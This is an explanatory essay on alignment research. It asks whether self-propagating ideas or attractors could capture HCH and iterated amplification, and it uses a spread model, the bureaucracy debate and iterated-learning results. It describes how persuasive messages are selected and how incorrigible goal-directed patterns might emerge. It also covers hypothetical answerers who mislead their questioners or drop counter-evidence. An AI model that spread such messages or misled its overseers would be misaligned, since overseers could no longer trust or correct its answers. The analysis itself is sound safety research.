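# Can self-propagating ideas capture a hierarchy of simulated humans?

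## How the schemes work and what capture means

Some proposals for safe advanced AI rely on an imagined institution made up of a vast number of copies of one trustworthy person, who together answer questions that the person could never answer alone. These proposals address a problem in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want from them. Developers train such systems partly by judging their output, and nobody can judge an answer that is beyond their understanding. If copies of a careful person split the hard question into easy ones, each copy only has to judge a piece he understands, and the assembled answer may deserve roughly the trust people already place in him.

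The best-known design of this kind is HCH, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described in 2016. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", and the system, like its name, contains itself. A recurring objection is that a bad idea might take it over. An argument, a worry or a way of framing things could arise among the simulated humans and make those who read it pass it on, whether or not it is true or useful. The final answer would then reflect this self-propagating idea more than the question.

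### One question, down the tree and back up

Christiano's definition involves a person, Hugh, and a question-answering machine. Hugh receives a question and may put questions of his own to the machine. The machine returns exactly what Hugh would answer if he received that question and had the same machine to consult. Write H(q, M) for the answer that Hugh gives to question q with the help of machine M. HCH is then a machine for which

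HCH(q) = H(q, HCH).

Unrolling the equation gives a tree with Hugh at the top, copies of Hugh below him, and more copies below them. Each of these simulated people is an *answerer*.

In a concrete version, suppose a computer runs a perfect simulation of Hugh for about two weeks of subjective time. He receives one question at the start and gives one answer at the end. In between, he can send questions to fresh copies of himself, each of whom also gets two weeks and can question further copies. The computer runs the copies so fast that their replies seem immediate to Hugh. Otherwise, the whole tree of copies would have to finish within Hugh's two weeks, and they would be of little help.

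A good trial question is how someone should invest $100,000 to do the most social good. It is one of the sample tasks in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by Ought, a research group that studied how people can divide up reasoning. The top answerer sends down smaller questions instead of answering this one directly. He might ask which kinds of project have strong evidence behind them, what it costs to avert one death with malaria nets, and what tends to go wrong when small donors choose for themselves.

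The answerer who gets the question about nets sees only that one sentence and doesn't know about the $100,000. He splits the question again, asking what it costs to deliver a net, how long a net lasts, and how much it lowers the death rate among children who sleep under it. The answerer with the delivery question finds a figure, checks it, and replies without asking anyone else. The nets answerer combines the three figures he gets back, notes that the one on death rates is the least certain, and sends up a single number with a range. The top answerer reads this alongside his other two replies and writes a recommendation, having read perhaps a few pages and never seen the delivery figure.

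Trees like this grow quickly. If every answerer asks ten questions and the tree goes ten levels below the top, it holds about eleven billion answerers. At two weeks each, they do more than 400 million years of thinking in total, but the top answerer receives only ten written replies.

Real computers are finite, so the asking has to stop somewhere. Ought suggests giving each answerer a limited budget of calls to divide among sub-questions. Stopping also removes an oddity in the equation. Suppose Hugh answers a question "yes" if a copy tells him yes, and "no" if a copy tells him no. Both answers satisfy the equation, but there are no grounds for either. In a finite tree, someone at the bottom has to answer without help, so the answer can't rest only on what other copies say.

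### Longer exchanges

*Epistemology of HCH* explains that the design described so far is now called *weak HCH* because Christiano later extended the definition. In weak HCH, an answerer gets one question, gives one answer and is gone, whereas *strong HCH* allows conversations.

Ought describes how that can work. Whoever creates an answerer receives a reference to him, which works like an address. A message sent there returns a reply and a second address, which refers to the answerer as he is after the exchange. The questioner can follow up at the new address, or go back to the old one and try a different question. Messages can also contain addresses, so one answerer can put another in touch with a third. Answerers can pass on references to documents in the same way, such as a list with a million entries that nobody has to read in full. Christiano's meta-execution procedure extends this so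 that no answerer sees the whole question.

The difference matters a lot for how ideas spread. In weak HCH, only the person who asked a question reads the answer. What he read can then spread only by influencing his next questions, which go to fresh copies, and his own answer, which goes up one level. In strong HCH, an idea can travel with the address of someone who will argue for it. But a questioner who finds a reply suspicious can also go back and press the person who wrote it, which he can't do in weak HCH.

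### Training a model to stand in for the tree

Nobody can simulate a person perfectly, let alone eleven billion times. Iterated amplification is a training method meant to get close to the same result with machine learning. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe it roughly as follows:

1. A model starts out answering at random. Its help is worthless, so a human expert answers whatever he can manage alone, and the model learns to copy those simple answers.
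2. The expert now takes several copies of the model as assistants. He splits a harder question, the copies answer the parts, and he combines the results. This is the *amplification* step.
3. The model trains on the questions and answers that this slow team produced, until it can give similar answers by itself in one go. This is *distillation*.
4. The improved model becomes the new assistant, and the cycle repeats.

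In the actual set-up, these processes run at the same time, and a second model learns to imitate how the expert splits questions, which saves him time. Each round in effect adds one more level to the tree.

The result only approximates HCH. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, notes that a model trained to imitate a human who has the model's help reaches HCH only in the limit of infinite data, infinite model size and infinite training time. Christiano and his co-authors also say plainly that the hierarchy is a means of training the model. The finished model doesn't contain a tree of simulated humans, and it may reach its answers by quite different means.

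Christiano and colleagues also tested their method only on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and a hand-written program split up the problems instead of a human like Hugh. The method learned these tasks almost as fast as ordinary training on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of worked decompositions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. These results are decent evidence that the training loop can be stable, but not evidence about whether ideas spread between people, since the experiments had no people in them and nothing to be persuaded of.

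With distillation, a bad idea would enter during training and spread from one generation of the model to the next. It appears in the team's answers, the model learns to reproduce it, and the next team encounters it when they consult that model. The finished model may contain no notes passed from one answerer to another, so someone who examined only the last generation might find no chain of messages to read.

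Hubinger hopes that developers can ensure that all the optimisation comes from the humans and none from "memetic selection", a process in which the ideas best at getting repeated crowd out the rest, whatever their merit. He thinks this should be possible because the ideal system consists entirely of humans and the developers control what those humans do. The safety case rests on this hope, but he grants that the humans in the tree might end up following some harmful policy by accident.

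### Oracles and counterfactual questions

Other designs ask an oracle, a system that only answers questions, what a certain person or group would say. *Just Imitate Humans?*, a forum discussion of one such plan, starts from a household of people who take turns at a computer. A model learns to predict what they would type, and the developers run many fast copies of it. In one variant, the model defers to the real household whenever their reply would probably change its predictions a lot, so unfamiliar situations tend to go to real people. The discussion also covers having the copies work for one another in a management hierarchy, which looks a lot like HCH with a household in Hugh's place.

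The discussion also covers a *counterfactual oracle*, which is trained to predict how people would answer a question. On randomly chosen occasions, people answer without seeing the oracle's output, and an automatic procedure scores the output on how close it came to their answer. On the other occasions, people use the oracle's answer and it gets no score. Nobody reads the scored outputs, so training doesn't reward the oracle for manipulating people. The scheme doesn't prevent mistakes that people would have talked themselves into, because an accurate prediction of their answer includes those mistakes.

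Tamsin Leake's proposal, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), uses a real stretch of time in which a person receives a piece of data, the question, and later produces another, the answer. The AI has to work out what the answer would have been if the question had been different. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, write this out as mathematics so that it can serve as an AI's formally stated goal. The hard part is defining "the same question slot" in a world that never happened. An earlier post, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, uses a function that splits a world into the piece of data and everything else, then puts a different piece of data in the gap. For most other worlds the split yields garbage, and the plan relies on the good cases outweighing it.

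Each interval is short, but the answer from one can contain the question for another. A long deliberation then becomes a network of counterfactual intervals, and in each one the same person reads a message from another version of himself. The same structure makes self-propagating ideas a concern for HCH, and it is present here even if nobody builds a tree.

The general approach predates both names. Christiano's 2012 essay "A formalization of indirect normativity" defined an AI's goal as whatever a simulated person would settle on after long deliberation with access to enormous computing power.

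### Errors, attacks and ideas that spread

A system built from Hughs can give a bad answer for several reasons, which people who argue about HCH sometimes fail to distinguish. The charity question can illustrate three of them.

An answerer may make a careless mistake, such as misreading a column and reporting that a net costs $50 to deliver instead of the $5 given in the source. Another copy with the same question would probably get it right. As Ought observes, the chance that at least one call goes wrong rises with the number of calls. If each answerer fails one time in a hundred, a group of a hundred has about a 63% chance of at least one failure. If the mistakes are independent, asking three answerers the same question and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of a wrong majority to about three in ten thousand. Christiano calls building on this method "reliability amplification".

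Voting among copies of Hugh doesn't help when the fault lies in how Hugh reads. If a passage in a document convinces him that an honest answer will get somebody killed, and he decides to mislead whoever asked, every other copy who reads it will do the same. An input like this, which makes an answerer stop cooperating and works on every identical copy, is an *attack*. Nobody has to design an attack, since an answerer can come across such a passage or thought during honest research. Less dramatic inputs also affect every copy. If Hugh always misreads a badly labelled chart, a thousand copies of him will give the same wrong answer.

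A self-propagating idea differs from both of these failures because it turns its readers into people who make the same mistake. The man with the $50 figure passes up a wrong number, and the misled Hugh passes up a useless or dishonest answer, but neither has that effect on his reader. Suppose the answerer who studies small donors becomes sincerely convinced that every charity estimate neglects the effect of aid on political institutions. He adds a line to his answer: "Don't rely on any of these figures until you have asked all your sources about institutions, and warn whoever reads your report." His reader thinks this is prudent, so he asks his sources, gets back many worried replies about institutions, and puts the warning in his own answer. A few levels up, the top answerer reads a stack of reports that all recommend spending the $100,000 on research into institutions.

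A system is *captured* when a self-propagating idea, rather than good reasoning about the question, determines its final answer. If half the tree repeats the warning about institutions but the top answerer ignores it and reads the evidence on nets, the system is not captured. Agreement doesn't prove capture either, because a valid proof also convinces nearly everyone who reads it and gets passed on. The test is whether the answer still depends on the facts. For example, it is a strong sign of capture if the recommendation would have been the same had nets cost half as much or saved twice as many children, because the reports would have been about institutions anyway.

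Nobody in the example lies or wants to take anything over. Each answerer does his job by passing on what strikes him as important. Ought describes a related worry that some failures in large trees of this kind go unnoticed because everyone acts sensibly on what he can see, no single step looks like a mistake, and nobody sees the whole. Across a great many answers, selection favors the remarks that come with a reason to repeat them. So choosing a more honest Hugh would help against deliberate sabotage but not against this problem. It might even make the problem slightly worse, since a conscientious man is less likely to keep a warning to himself.

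### Where the views divide

Most disagreements about capture stem from differences on four points.

One is how readily ideas spread. In weak HCH, ten readers in a row must pass on an idea that starts at the bottom of a ten-level tree for it to reach the top. Suppose it arises in one in every hundred million bottom-level answerers, which gives it a hundred starting points in a tree of the size above. If each reader independently passes it on half the time, the expected number of unbroken lines to the top is about 0.1. If each reader passes it on nine times in ten, the expected number is about 35. The figures are invented, but they show that the result depends heavily on how often readers pass ideas on, which nobody has measured for people in Hugh's position. Some authors think that a large search will find very persuasive ideas, others that ordinary habits of thought account for most of the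 spread, and others that the dangerous cases are rare enough to screen out.

That calculation assumes the readers are independent, which is disputed. Ten copies of Hugh have the same blind spots, so whatever persuades one will probably persuade the next, and a copy that checks the others' work may miss the errors that most need catching. Simulating a household or a research group instead of one person should help, but how much depends on how differently its members think.

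A *bandwidth limit* caps how much text may pass between two answerers. This leaves less room for both seductive arguments and good ones. The defence works only if people can split hard questions into small pieces without losing what made them hard. Charity estimates split up fairly well, but it is much less clear that a problem in philosophy or the design of a safe AI can be split this way.

How serious the risk of capture is depends on what it is compared with. Human researchers also follow fashions, and a person who thinks about one problem for years is in a sense passing notes to his later selves, including some that would be better discarded. A 5% chance of capture would be poor compared with a perfect reasoner, but it could be an improvement on a human research field that has to solve the same problem against a deadline.

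## The view that large hierarchies favour persuasive answers

Someone can accept that every answerer is honest and sensible and still expect capture, because there are so many answers. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher and a critic of HCH, gave an example in an online discussion in 2022. An answerer far down the tree ignores his question and instead writes that the person who asked the question at the top "urgently needs to know X", with an argument for X. If the argument persuades his reader, the reader includes it in his own answer, and the next reader may do the same. The message keeps rising as long as each reader finds it persuasive, and the truth of X helps only to the extent that true claims are more persuasive.

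A single message like this would probably fail with one of its first few readers. But the tree in the charity example has about eleven billion answerers, and if one in a million writes such a message, there will be eleven thousand messages. As these move up the tree, some readers will receive several and have to choose which to pass on. These repeated choices have much the same effect as a deliberate search for persuasive text, and Wentworth concludes that the top answerer may receive extremely persuasive messages, drawn from an exponentially large pool.

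In weak HCH, the answerer who looks up the delivery cost of a net doesn't know what the top question is. His X therefore has to be something almost anyone would find urgent, such as a warning that all published evidence is unreliable or that the system itself is in danger. Most ideas fail this test, but one that passes can start in any branch of the tree, whatever the top question is.

Christiano himself accepts that this kind of selection happens. In his defence of security amplification (combining answerers into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them), he asks whether a group of cooperative people will be cooperative as a group. One reason for doubt, he writes, is that the group applies selection pressure to the patterns and behaviours that spread through it, and these may become "powerful incorrigible consequentialists", meaning things that select actions for their results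 and resist correction. For example, the answerers might share habits about which sources to trust and which doubts to drop. If the habits that deflect criticism last longest, the group could behave as if it had a goal that none of its members has.

This claim is stronger and more speculative than Wentworth's, which only requires messages to be catchy. A ten-level tree allows ten rounds of selection, which is very few for anything goal-directed to evolve by trial and error. But the people rewording the ideas are intelligent, so the process may need fewer rounds than blind mutation would. Christiano thinks the problem is probably solvable if developers apply reliability and security amplification to whole groups as well as to individuals. He also admits that the tools for analysing it don't exist yet and that he finds it confusing.

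### A model of the spread

A small model shows why size could matter so much. Its numbers are only an illustration.

Let q be the chance that an answer at a given level carries the idea. An answerer one level up reads b sub-answers before he writes his own. Each of them carries the idea with chance q, and one that does will make him pass it on with chance s, so each sub-answer infects him with chance s·q. He may also think of the idea himself, with chance p. His answer stays clean only if he doesn't think of it and none of the b sub-answers infects him. This gives

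q(next level) = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − s·q)^b.

Answerers at the bottom of the tree have no sub-answers to read, so q starts out equal to p. Suppose p is one in a million and everyone above the bottom level reads ten sub-answers. The table gives q for three values of s.

| Levels above the bottom | s = 0.05 | s = 0.1 | s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 6 | 2 in a million | 7 in a million | 127 in a million |
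| 10 | 2 in a million | 11 in a million | 0.2% |
| 15 | 2 in a million | 16 in a million | 6% |
| 20 | 2 in a million | 21 in a million | 66% |
| 25 | 2 in a million | 26 in a million | 84% |

When one infected sub-answer in twenty persuades its reader, the idea is never more than about twice as common as it would be if nobody passed it on. When one in five does, the idea becomes roughly twice as common at each level. Its frequency reaches 0.00013 six levels above the bottom, passes one half at the nineteenth level and settles near 0.84 a few levels later.

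The reason is easier to see from the top of the tree. With s = 0.2, an average of two of the ten replies that the top answerer reads would win him over if they carried the idea. The writers of those two replies each read two such replies on average, and so on down the tree. If we call a chain of such replies an open line, about a thousand open lines run from the top to answerers ten levels down, and about a million run to answerers twenty levels down. An idea that occurs to one person in a million will then probably reach the top along one of them. The figure stays at 0.84 because in the remaining cases all the lines happen to end early. With s = 0.05, each answerer reads an average of only 0.5 such replies, so the lines soon end however large the tree is.

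The product b·s, called the *reproduction number*, separates these cases. In the study of epidemics, the term means the average number of people whom one infected person infects. In weak HCH an answer has only one reader, so it can infect at most one other answer, and the number of infected answers falls from one level to the next. But each level has a tenth as many answers as the level below, so the infected share still grows by a factor of b·s while the idea is rare. If b·s is above 1, the share climbs until it levels off. With ten sub-answers, it levels off at about a third of all answers when b·s is 1.2 and at 84% when b·s is 2. If b·s is below 1, the share settles near p/(1 − b·s). The term has its ordinary meaning in strong HCH, where an idea's advocate can talk to many people, and in iterated amplification, where thousands of later answers may draw on one model's output.

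Width sets the threshold that s must exceed for an idea to grow. The threshold is 0.1 if each answerer reads ten replies and 0.01 if each reads a hundred. Extra depth makes a large difference only when s is above the threshold. With s = 0.2, the top answer carries the idea in about one case in 500 when the tree has ten levels below it, and in two cases in three when it has twenty.

A tree of this width with twenty levels would have more than a hundred billion billion answerers, too many for anyone to run. Training can approximate one, however, because each round of iterated amplification in effect adds a level. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who is more hopeful than Wentworth about these schemes, argues that experience with human institutions may not carry over, because a hundred rounds with two sub-questions each would approximate a bureaucracy of 2^100 agents. Such a tree is deep but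 very narrow, so in the model an idea would grow only if each infected reply persuaded its reader more than half the time.

### Competition between messages

So far s has been fixed, but some ideas, and some wordings of the same idea, persuade better than others. Suppose a mild version of the warning about institutions has s = 0.12, while an alarming version has s = 0.24 but arises a thousand times less often. Both have a reproduction number above 1, so both grow, but the alarming version doubles relative to the mild one at every level. Among the warnings that started at the bottom, the alarming version catches up after ten levels, and after another ten it is about a thousand times as common. The average persuasiveness of the surviving messages rises even though no reader has become more gullible.

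New versions also appear at every level of the tree, since each reader puts the idea in their own words. Wentworth expects people to leave out evidence against their own answers, more by reflex than by intent. An answer without its counter-evidence tends to persuade better, so it travels further, and the next reader cannot tell what is missing. Similarly, in versions of HCH with longer exchanges, he expects that when a prediction fails and the answerers try to trace the error, those who successfully blame someone else's sub-question will keep their influence.

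This makes it risky to reason from the average idea. The typical stray remark in a tree might have a reproduction number of 0.5 and disappear within a few levels. But if one variant in ten thousand has a reproduction number of 3, the top answerer is likely to see that variant.

This part of the argument is weaker if such messages are rare. If they arise only once in a million answers, two of them will almost never reach the same reader near the bottom of the tree. They will compete there with ordinary answers to ordinary questions, and compete directly with each other only after they have become common. Wentworth's picture, in which messages collide and are sorted on the way up, fits better if answerers go off-topic much more often than that.

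Selection also favours good arguments, because people are usually more easily persuaded of things that are true and well supported. If they weren't, no kind of discussion would help anyone. But this link may break down among the most persuasive messages. Christiano similarly argues that a hard enough search for whatever earns a human's approval will probably find cases in which the human approves of something unreasonable. It is unclear whether ten rounds of selection in a tree amount to a search that hard. That depends on how much more persuasive the best message is than the typical one, which the model does not estimate.

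### What the model leaves out

The most serious simplification is that each infected reply has an independent chance of persuading its reader, although the readers are copies of one man. Suppose that one idea in five persuades Hugh every time, and the other four never do. The average s is still 0.2, but the persuasive kind has a reproduction number of 10, and its share of the answers reaches about 20% six levels up and 89% at the seventh. With independent readers, the shares at those levels were 0.013% and 0.025%. Making the persuasive kind rarer only delays its spread. If one idea in a thousand were of that kind, its share would still be above one half nine levels up. The top answerer is safe from such ideas only if they are so rare that the whole tree is unlikely to produce even one.

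Width may also matter less than b·s implies. A reader with a hundred replies gives each less attention than a reader with ten, and he still has to write an answer of reasonable length. If s is inversely proportional to b, wider trees are no more dangerous than narrow ones. However, agreement between replies could make an idea that is already fairly common spread faster than the formula implies, because a reader who would dismiss one odd warning may take it seriously when it appears in four of his ten replies.

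The formula also tracks ideas only as they move up the hierarchy. But an answerer who has read a worrying first reply can ask further questions, and the worry will affect how he words them. The copies who receive those questions then start with the idea in mind, so their answers may look like independent confirmation of it.

Other omissions make the model too pessimistic. It leaves out majority votes, second readers, people who notice that an answer about institutions doesn't answer a question about nets, and the loss of content when people summarise summaries. It also counts an answer as infected if it merely contains the idea, which is a weaker condition than capture.

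The model therefore can't give a probability of capture. In the model, capture is possible even when readers are honest and the idea is very rare, and a modest change in how often people pass things on can move a deep tree from safe to unsafe. A developer who wants to rely on such a tree would need evidence that b·s stays below 1 for the most contagious idea likely to turn up, which is much harder to show than that answerers are usually sensible.

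### The comparison with bureaucracies

Wentworth's broader case against HCH rests on experience with human organisations. He calls the scheme "The Infinite Bureaucracy" and asks why anyone would expect it to work better than finite bureaucracies do. He describes his attack as a deliberately one-sided rant and says his considered opinion is usually kinder.

Wentworth thinks that messages in an HCH tree are subject to the same kind of selection that produces office politics, which operates whatever people intend. If the managers who happen to overstate their department's importance get more staff, most of the staff will soon work for such managers, although none of them set out to deceive anybody. The obvious objection is that the people in HCH are all trying to help, while real departments fight over budgets and status. Wentworth answers that most real bureaucrats are decent people who are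 also trying to help.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who is sceptical of HCH, objected that this generalises too quickly from offices to trees of copies. Real employees have differing interests and values, even when they consciously mean to help, whereas copies of one person share theirs. Employees are also expensive, so organisations have to economise on coordinators, whereas a tree can add them almost for free. For the first point, Dai drew on economic models of why large firms exist and why monopolies do harm, in which the participants want different things. He argued that most of the inefficiency in these models disappears if the participants share the same interests.

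Wentworth drew a different lesson from the same literature, which was that people who share a goal still need to find out who knows what and which contribution made the difference. Prices, for instance, carry information as well as incentives. Another participant supported him with an example from a shared house early in the pandemic. The housemates trusted one another to be completely honest, yet they spent hours each week negotiating what each of them could do. They then agreed that everyone could do as they liked but would pay the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection they took on, and most of the negotiating stopped. Dai accepted that prices can help people who trust one another, but replied that laborious work is less of a problem for a system with unlimited free labour.

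Much of this exchange concerns whether HCH would be good at solving problems, which is a separate question from whether it could be captured. Wentworth also cites an experiment about problem solving, in which Ought passed mathematical programming puzzles along a line of people who each had about five minutes and could read their predecessors' notes. One participant told him that the notes were mostly useless, that people kept repeating work, and that eventually someone would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle alone. This is decent evidence that thinking is hard to divide into short turns. It is also mildly reassuring about contagion, because people who ignore their predecessors' notes will not pass on the bad ideas in them.

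Dai's two differences protect less against selection among messages than against office politics. Selection needs only answers that vary and readers who pass some of them on more than others. It doesn't need rival interests or a shortage of staff, and the spread model includes neither. The differences can still change the model's parameters. Shared interests should lower p, since no one plants a message to advance his own career. They may also raise s, because a reader who knows that the writer is an honest copy of himself has less reason to be suspicious. Copies that are easy to make allow wider and deeper trees, which favour spread. They also allow more checking, which could matter more if the checkers don't share the errors of those they check.

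Shah added a stronger argument for optimism. In a human organisation, every employee has to learn the procedures, so the work of training grows with the number of staff. When one model fills every post, developers can put a great deal of effort into a good procedure and only have to do so once. Wentworth accepted this, but thought that a safety case relying on it should make it central and test it on people now. Shah granted that selection of this kind could turn out to be a major problem, but he sees no good evidence from real organisations that it is enough by itself to make teams of agents not worth having.

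A procedure could screen out the crude message in Wentworth's example. If every answerer has instructions to discard anything irrelevant to his question, the first one to read an unprompted announcement that the top-level asker urgently needs to know X will rarely pass it on. The warning about institutions is harder to screen out because it is relevant and a careful person would want to include it. A rule strict enough to block it would also keep an answerer from reporting a real flaw in the data on nets.

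Wentworth is less sure about the danger than his example suggests. He told another participant that he would be a lot more optimistic if the simulated people could run experiments. He also doubts that selection among messages would cripple a society of his own copies, because they would be on the lookout for it. He isn't confident of this, and he is far more pessimistic about societies of nearly anyone else's copies. He suspects that most people believe an organisation of their own copies would avoid the usual failures, and that most of them are probably wrong.

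## The view that human thinking settles into self-sustaining patterns

Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2021 that an idea doesn't have to be rare or unusually persuasive to capture HCH. He suspects that when people keep reading one another's messages and writing new ones, the messages drift towards a few kinds of text that ordinary human psychology keeps reproducing. He calls each kind an *attractor*, a mathematical term for a set of states that a system moves into and then doesn't leave. In HCH, an attractor is a small subset of all possible messages, and an answerer who reads one message from it writes another that also belongs to it. The new message doesn't have to be a copy, since one gloomy letter can prompt a quite different gloomy letter.

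This view changes an assumption of the spread model, in which an idea occurred to one answerer in a million and had to travel a long way from its few starting points. An attractor can draw in messages that began as something else, so it may have starting points all over the tree.

### Patterns in questions and in answers

Steiner mostly discusses weak HCH, where questions go down the tree and answers come up. The questions are easier to analyse if we follow only the first one that each answerer asks. Each answerer writes this question before getting any replies, and all copies start out identical, so it is a function f(q) of only the question q that he received. The copy who receives f(q) first asks f(f(q)), and so on down the tree. This is an iterated function, and mathematicians know a lot about how such sequences behave. Later questions don't fit this scheme because they also depend on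 replies from below.

A tree can finish only if the sequence reaches someone who asks nothing. The sequence could go on forever if Hugh always responded to a question about malaria vaccines by asking about malaria drugs, and vice versa, so developers need a budget or some other rule to stop such loops. But a sequence that stops on time can still carry a pattern to the bottom of the tree. Suppose a very sad question makes Hugh sad, and his own first question is then sad too. The questions will still get smaller and run out, but everyone in the sequence will have worked in that mood.

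Answers are harder to analyse because each reader also has his own question and several other replies. A small set of replies is very unlikely to make Hugh give another answer from that set to every question he might be asked. Steiner therefore uses a weaker notion, the *probable attractor*. A set of answers is a probable attractor if it leads with high probability to another answer in the set, given the usual variation in everything else that affects the reader.

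How long a probable attractor lasts depends on how likely the pattern is to survive each reader. If that probability is 0.99, the pattern lasts ten levels about 90% of the time. It can last forever if each message fits the pattern better than the one before. For example, if the chance of a break starts at 10% and halves at every level, the pattern has about an 81% chance of never breaking.

Steiner doesn't know how common probable attractors are. They seem common when he imagines adding a little randomness to a system with true attractors, but rare when he imagines a machine that something keeps nudging into the worst nearby state. He also notes that the idea is useful only if HCH is deep enough for messages to settle and there are a few large attractors rather than an enormous number of tiny ones.

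### Why lasting patterns look ordinary

Each reader has to write a message out again to pass it on, so a lasting pattern has to repair itself, so that a reader who gets a slightly unusual version tends to write a more typical one. Steiner thinks a pattern of flashing lights, or some equivalent in text, that brainwashes people into passing it on would make a terrible attractor, because it works only in one exact form and stops working once somebody gets a detail wrong.

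As a toy example, suppose each rewriting adds a random error of typical size 1. If readers also halve the deviation they receive, the message's typical distance from the centre of the pattern levels off at about 1.15, however many people rewrite it. If they enlarge the deviation by a fifth instead, the typical distance is about 9 after ten rewritings.

The reader's own habits of thought and feeling repair a message in this way, so Steiner expects the largest and most stable attractors to look like exaggerated versions of ordinary human nature. At least one other researcher, who had been thinking about HCH in terms of flashing lights and similar texts, reported changing their mind significantly in response to this argument.

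Steiner also contrasts attractors with *adversarial examples*, inputs crafted to make an AI system fail. Adversarial examples are almost impossible to eliminate, but they seldom turn up unless an opponent is searching for them. Attractors are easier to remove by changing the system, but they can arise without an opponent because human nature leads people to them. Keeping hostile agents out of HCH would therefore leave the attractors in place.

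Steiner lists some candidates, which he calls speculation. One is a way of framing the problem. If Hugh gets a question framed in deaths averted per dollar, he will probably frame his own questions that way, though he would have been equally comfortable with another framing. Another is a message that spreads through normal reasoning, such as a convincing argument that everyone should be working on something else, or an apparent solution to the whole problem that seems too important to leave out. The warning about aid and institutions is an example. He also lists moods and writing styles, as in the example of sad text. The last is material that leads people by small steps to break sensible rules they had set themselves, such as a joke so funny they have to share it, or a seductive conspiracy theory.

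Only the last of these is bad in itself. A framing in terms of deaths averted may even be the right one. Steiner worries that these patterns last because of how people's minds work, and not necessarily because of good reasoning about the question. He also sees no reason to expect one big attractor of good reasoning, since a good answer about malaria nets has little in common with a good answer about the foundations of ethics. But the same conspiracy theory or despairing mood can arise when people think about either topic.

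### Philosophical luck

The problem is worst when Hugh needs to change his own outlook. Suppose the answer to the charity question depends on whether future generations count as much as people alive today. Every new copy of Hugh starts with his initial view on this. Few people make much philosophical progress in two weeks, so the copies will probably interpret the question, and the replies they get, in line with that view.

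Hugh may know this and try to correct for it. He can tell his copies to look everywhere for arguments that might change his mind, and they can tell their copies to do the same. Steiner argues that such a wide and deep search will mostly return attractors rather than the truth, because it selects for arguments that best survive being read and rewritten by many copies of Hugh. If Hugh searches cautiously, he will probably end up near where he began, but an adventurous search may lead him to views he has no good reason to hold. Steiner concludes that HCH is highly subject to "philosophical luck", meaning that its answer depends on the frame of mind Hugh happened to start in.

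This argument is much more convincing for questions whose answers are hard to check. If a bad framing distorts the estimate for malaria nets, someone can still compare that estimate with a count of deaths, and a mathematician who doubts a proof can go through it line by line. There is no similar test for the moral weight of future people, and Steiner limits his claim to searches about subjective matters. A philosopher who works on such a question for decades may drift in much the same way, so this kind of luck isn't unique to HCH.

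### Where a chain of learners ends up

Steiner has no measurements to support his picture, but there is a theorem about a similar process. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) analysed what happens to a language when each person learns it only from what the previous person said, a process called *iterated learning*. Their learners use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. Each learner starts with a *prior*, a probability for every hypothesis before seeing any data, and updates it on the data to get a *posterior*. The learner then picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to its posterior probability, and uses it to produce data for the next learner. All the learners have the same prior, as copies of Hugh would.

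The chain ends at the prior. After enough learners, the probability that someone holds a hypothesis h is just its prior probability P(h), whatever the first learner saw. To see why the chain stays there, suppose one generation already holds each hypothesis with its prior probability. The data d it produces then appear exactly as often as the next learner expects. If we average his posterior over data that appear as often as he expects, we get back his prior:

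Σ P(h | d) · P(d) = P(h), summed over all possible data d.

So the next generation has the same probabilities. Chains that start elsewhere move towards them, because the first data affect the chain only once, while the prior affects it at every step. The only condition is that there is enough noise, or enough overlap between hypotheses, for learners to move from any hypothesis to any other.

Suppose there are two hypotheses, A and B. Every learner starts out 80% confident in A, but B is true. The first learner gets a message from the world that points to the truth 70% of the time, and each later learner gets one that points to the previous learner's choice 70% of the time. If the first learner's message points to B, he still gives A a probability of 63%, and if it points to A, he gives A 90%. He then picks a hypothesis at random according to these probabilities, so he picks A about 71% of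 the time overall. The table shows this chain, one with messages that are 90% accurate, and two in which learners always choose the likelier hypothesis instead, all calculated with Griffiths and Kalish's formulas.

| Chance of choosing A when B is true | Random pick, 70% accurate | Random pick, 90% accurate | Likelier option, 70% accurate | Likelier option, 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner 1 | 71% | 37% | 100% | 10% |
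| Learner 2 | 79% | 57% | 100% | 18% |
| Learner 3 | 79.9% | 68% | 100% | 24% |
| Learner 10 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 45% |
| In the long run | 80% | 80% | 100% | 50% |

The figures in the last row would be the same if A were true, so in the long run none of these chains carries any information about the world. Clearer messages only slow the loss.

The theorem supports Steiner's view that a long series of messages comes to reflect its readers more than its source. It gives less support to his idea that ordinary tendencies become exaggerated. Learners who pick at random from the answers they find plausible end up exactly as biased as they began. The exaggeration comes from learners who always choose the likelier option. When messages are 70% accurate, they turn an 80% leaning into complete agreement. Hugh is probably closer to this second type, since someone asked for his best answer doesn't pick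 at random. But with clearer messages, the same habit leaves both options equally likely, so it doesn't always favour the original leaning.

A tree of answerers also has advantages over this chain. Nobody in the chain after the first learner observes the world, whereas answerers in HCH can consult sources at any level. The top answerer in HCH knows the original question and can restate it whenever the replies go off topic.

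New evidence at each step makes the outcome depend on the truth, but the chain still does no better than one person alone. Suppose each learner also makes his own observation, which is 70% accurate, and treats it and his predecessor's message as separate pieces of evidence. If he picks at random as before, the chain settles at a 72% chance of choosing A when B is true. A person who made one such observation and talked to nobody would choose A 71% of the time.

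Combining replies can help much more, depending on what they contain. Suppose B is true and ten answerers each consult a separate source that is right 70% of the time. If they report what their sources showed, a reader with the same prior who chooses the likelier option will choose B about 85% of the time. If each answerer reports only a best guess, every reply will be A, because a single source is never enough to overcome the prior. The reader then sees ten people agree and can't tell that most of their sources pointed to B. Instructing answerers to pass up evidence along with conclusions would therefore help a lot here. It would help less if the copies also misread their sources in the same way, which is a reason to want different people in the tree.

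### Chains of real people

The theorem assumes perfect reasoners, but psychologists have run such chains with real people since at least 1932. That year, Frederic Bartlett published experiments in which each participant reproduced a story or picture from memory and the next participant worked from that version. He concluded that the reproductions came to fit people's existing expectations, but his materials were too complex to show what those expectations had been beforehand.

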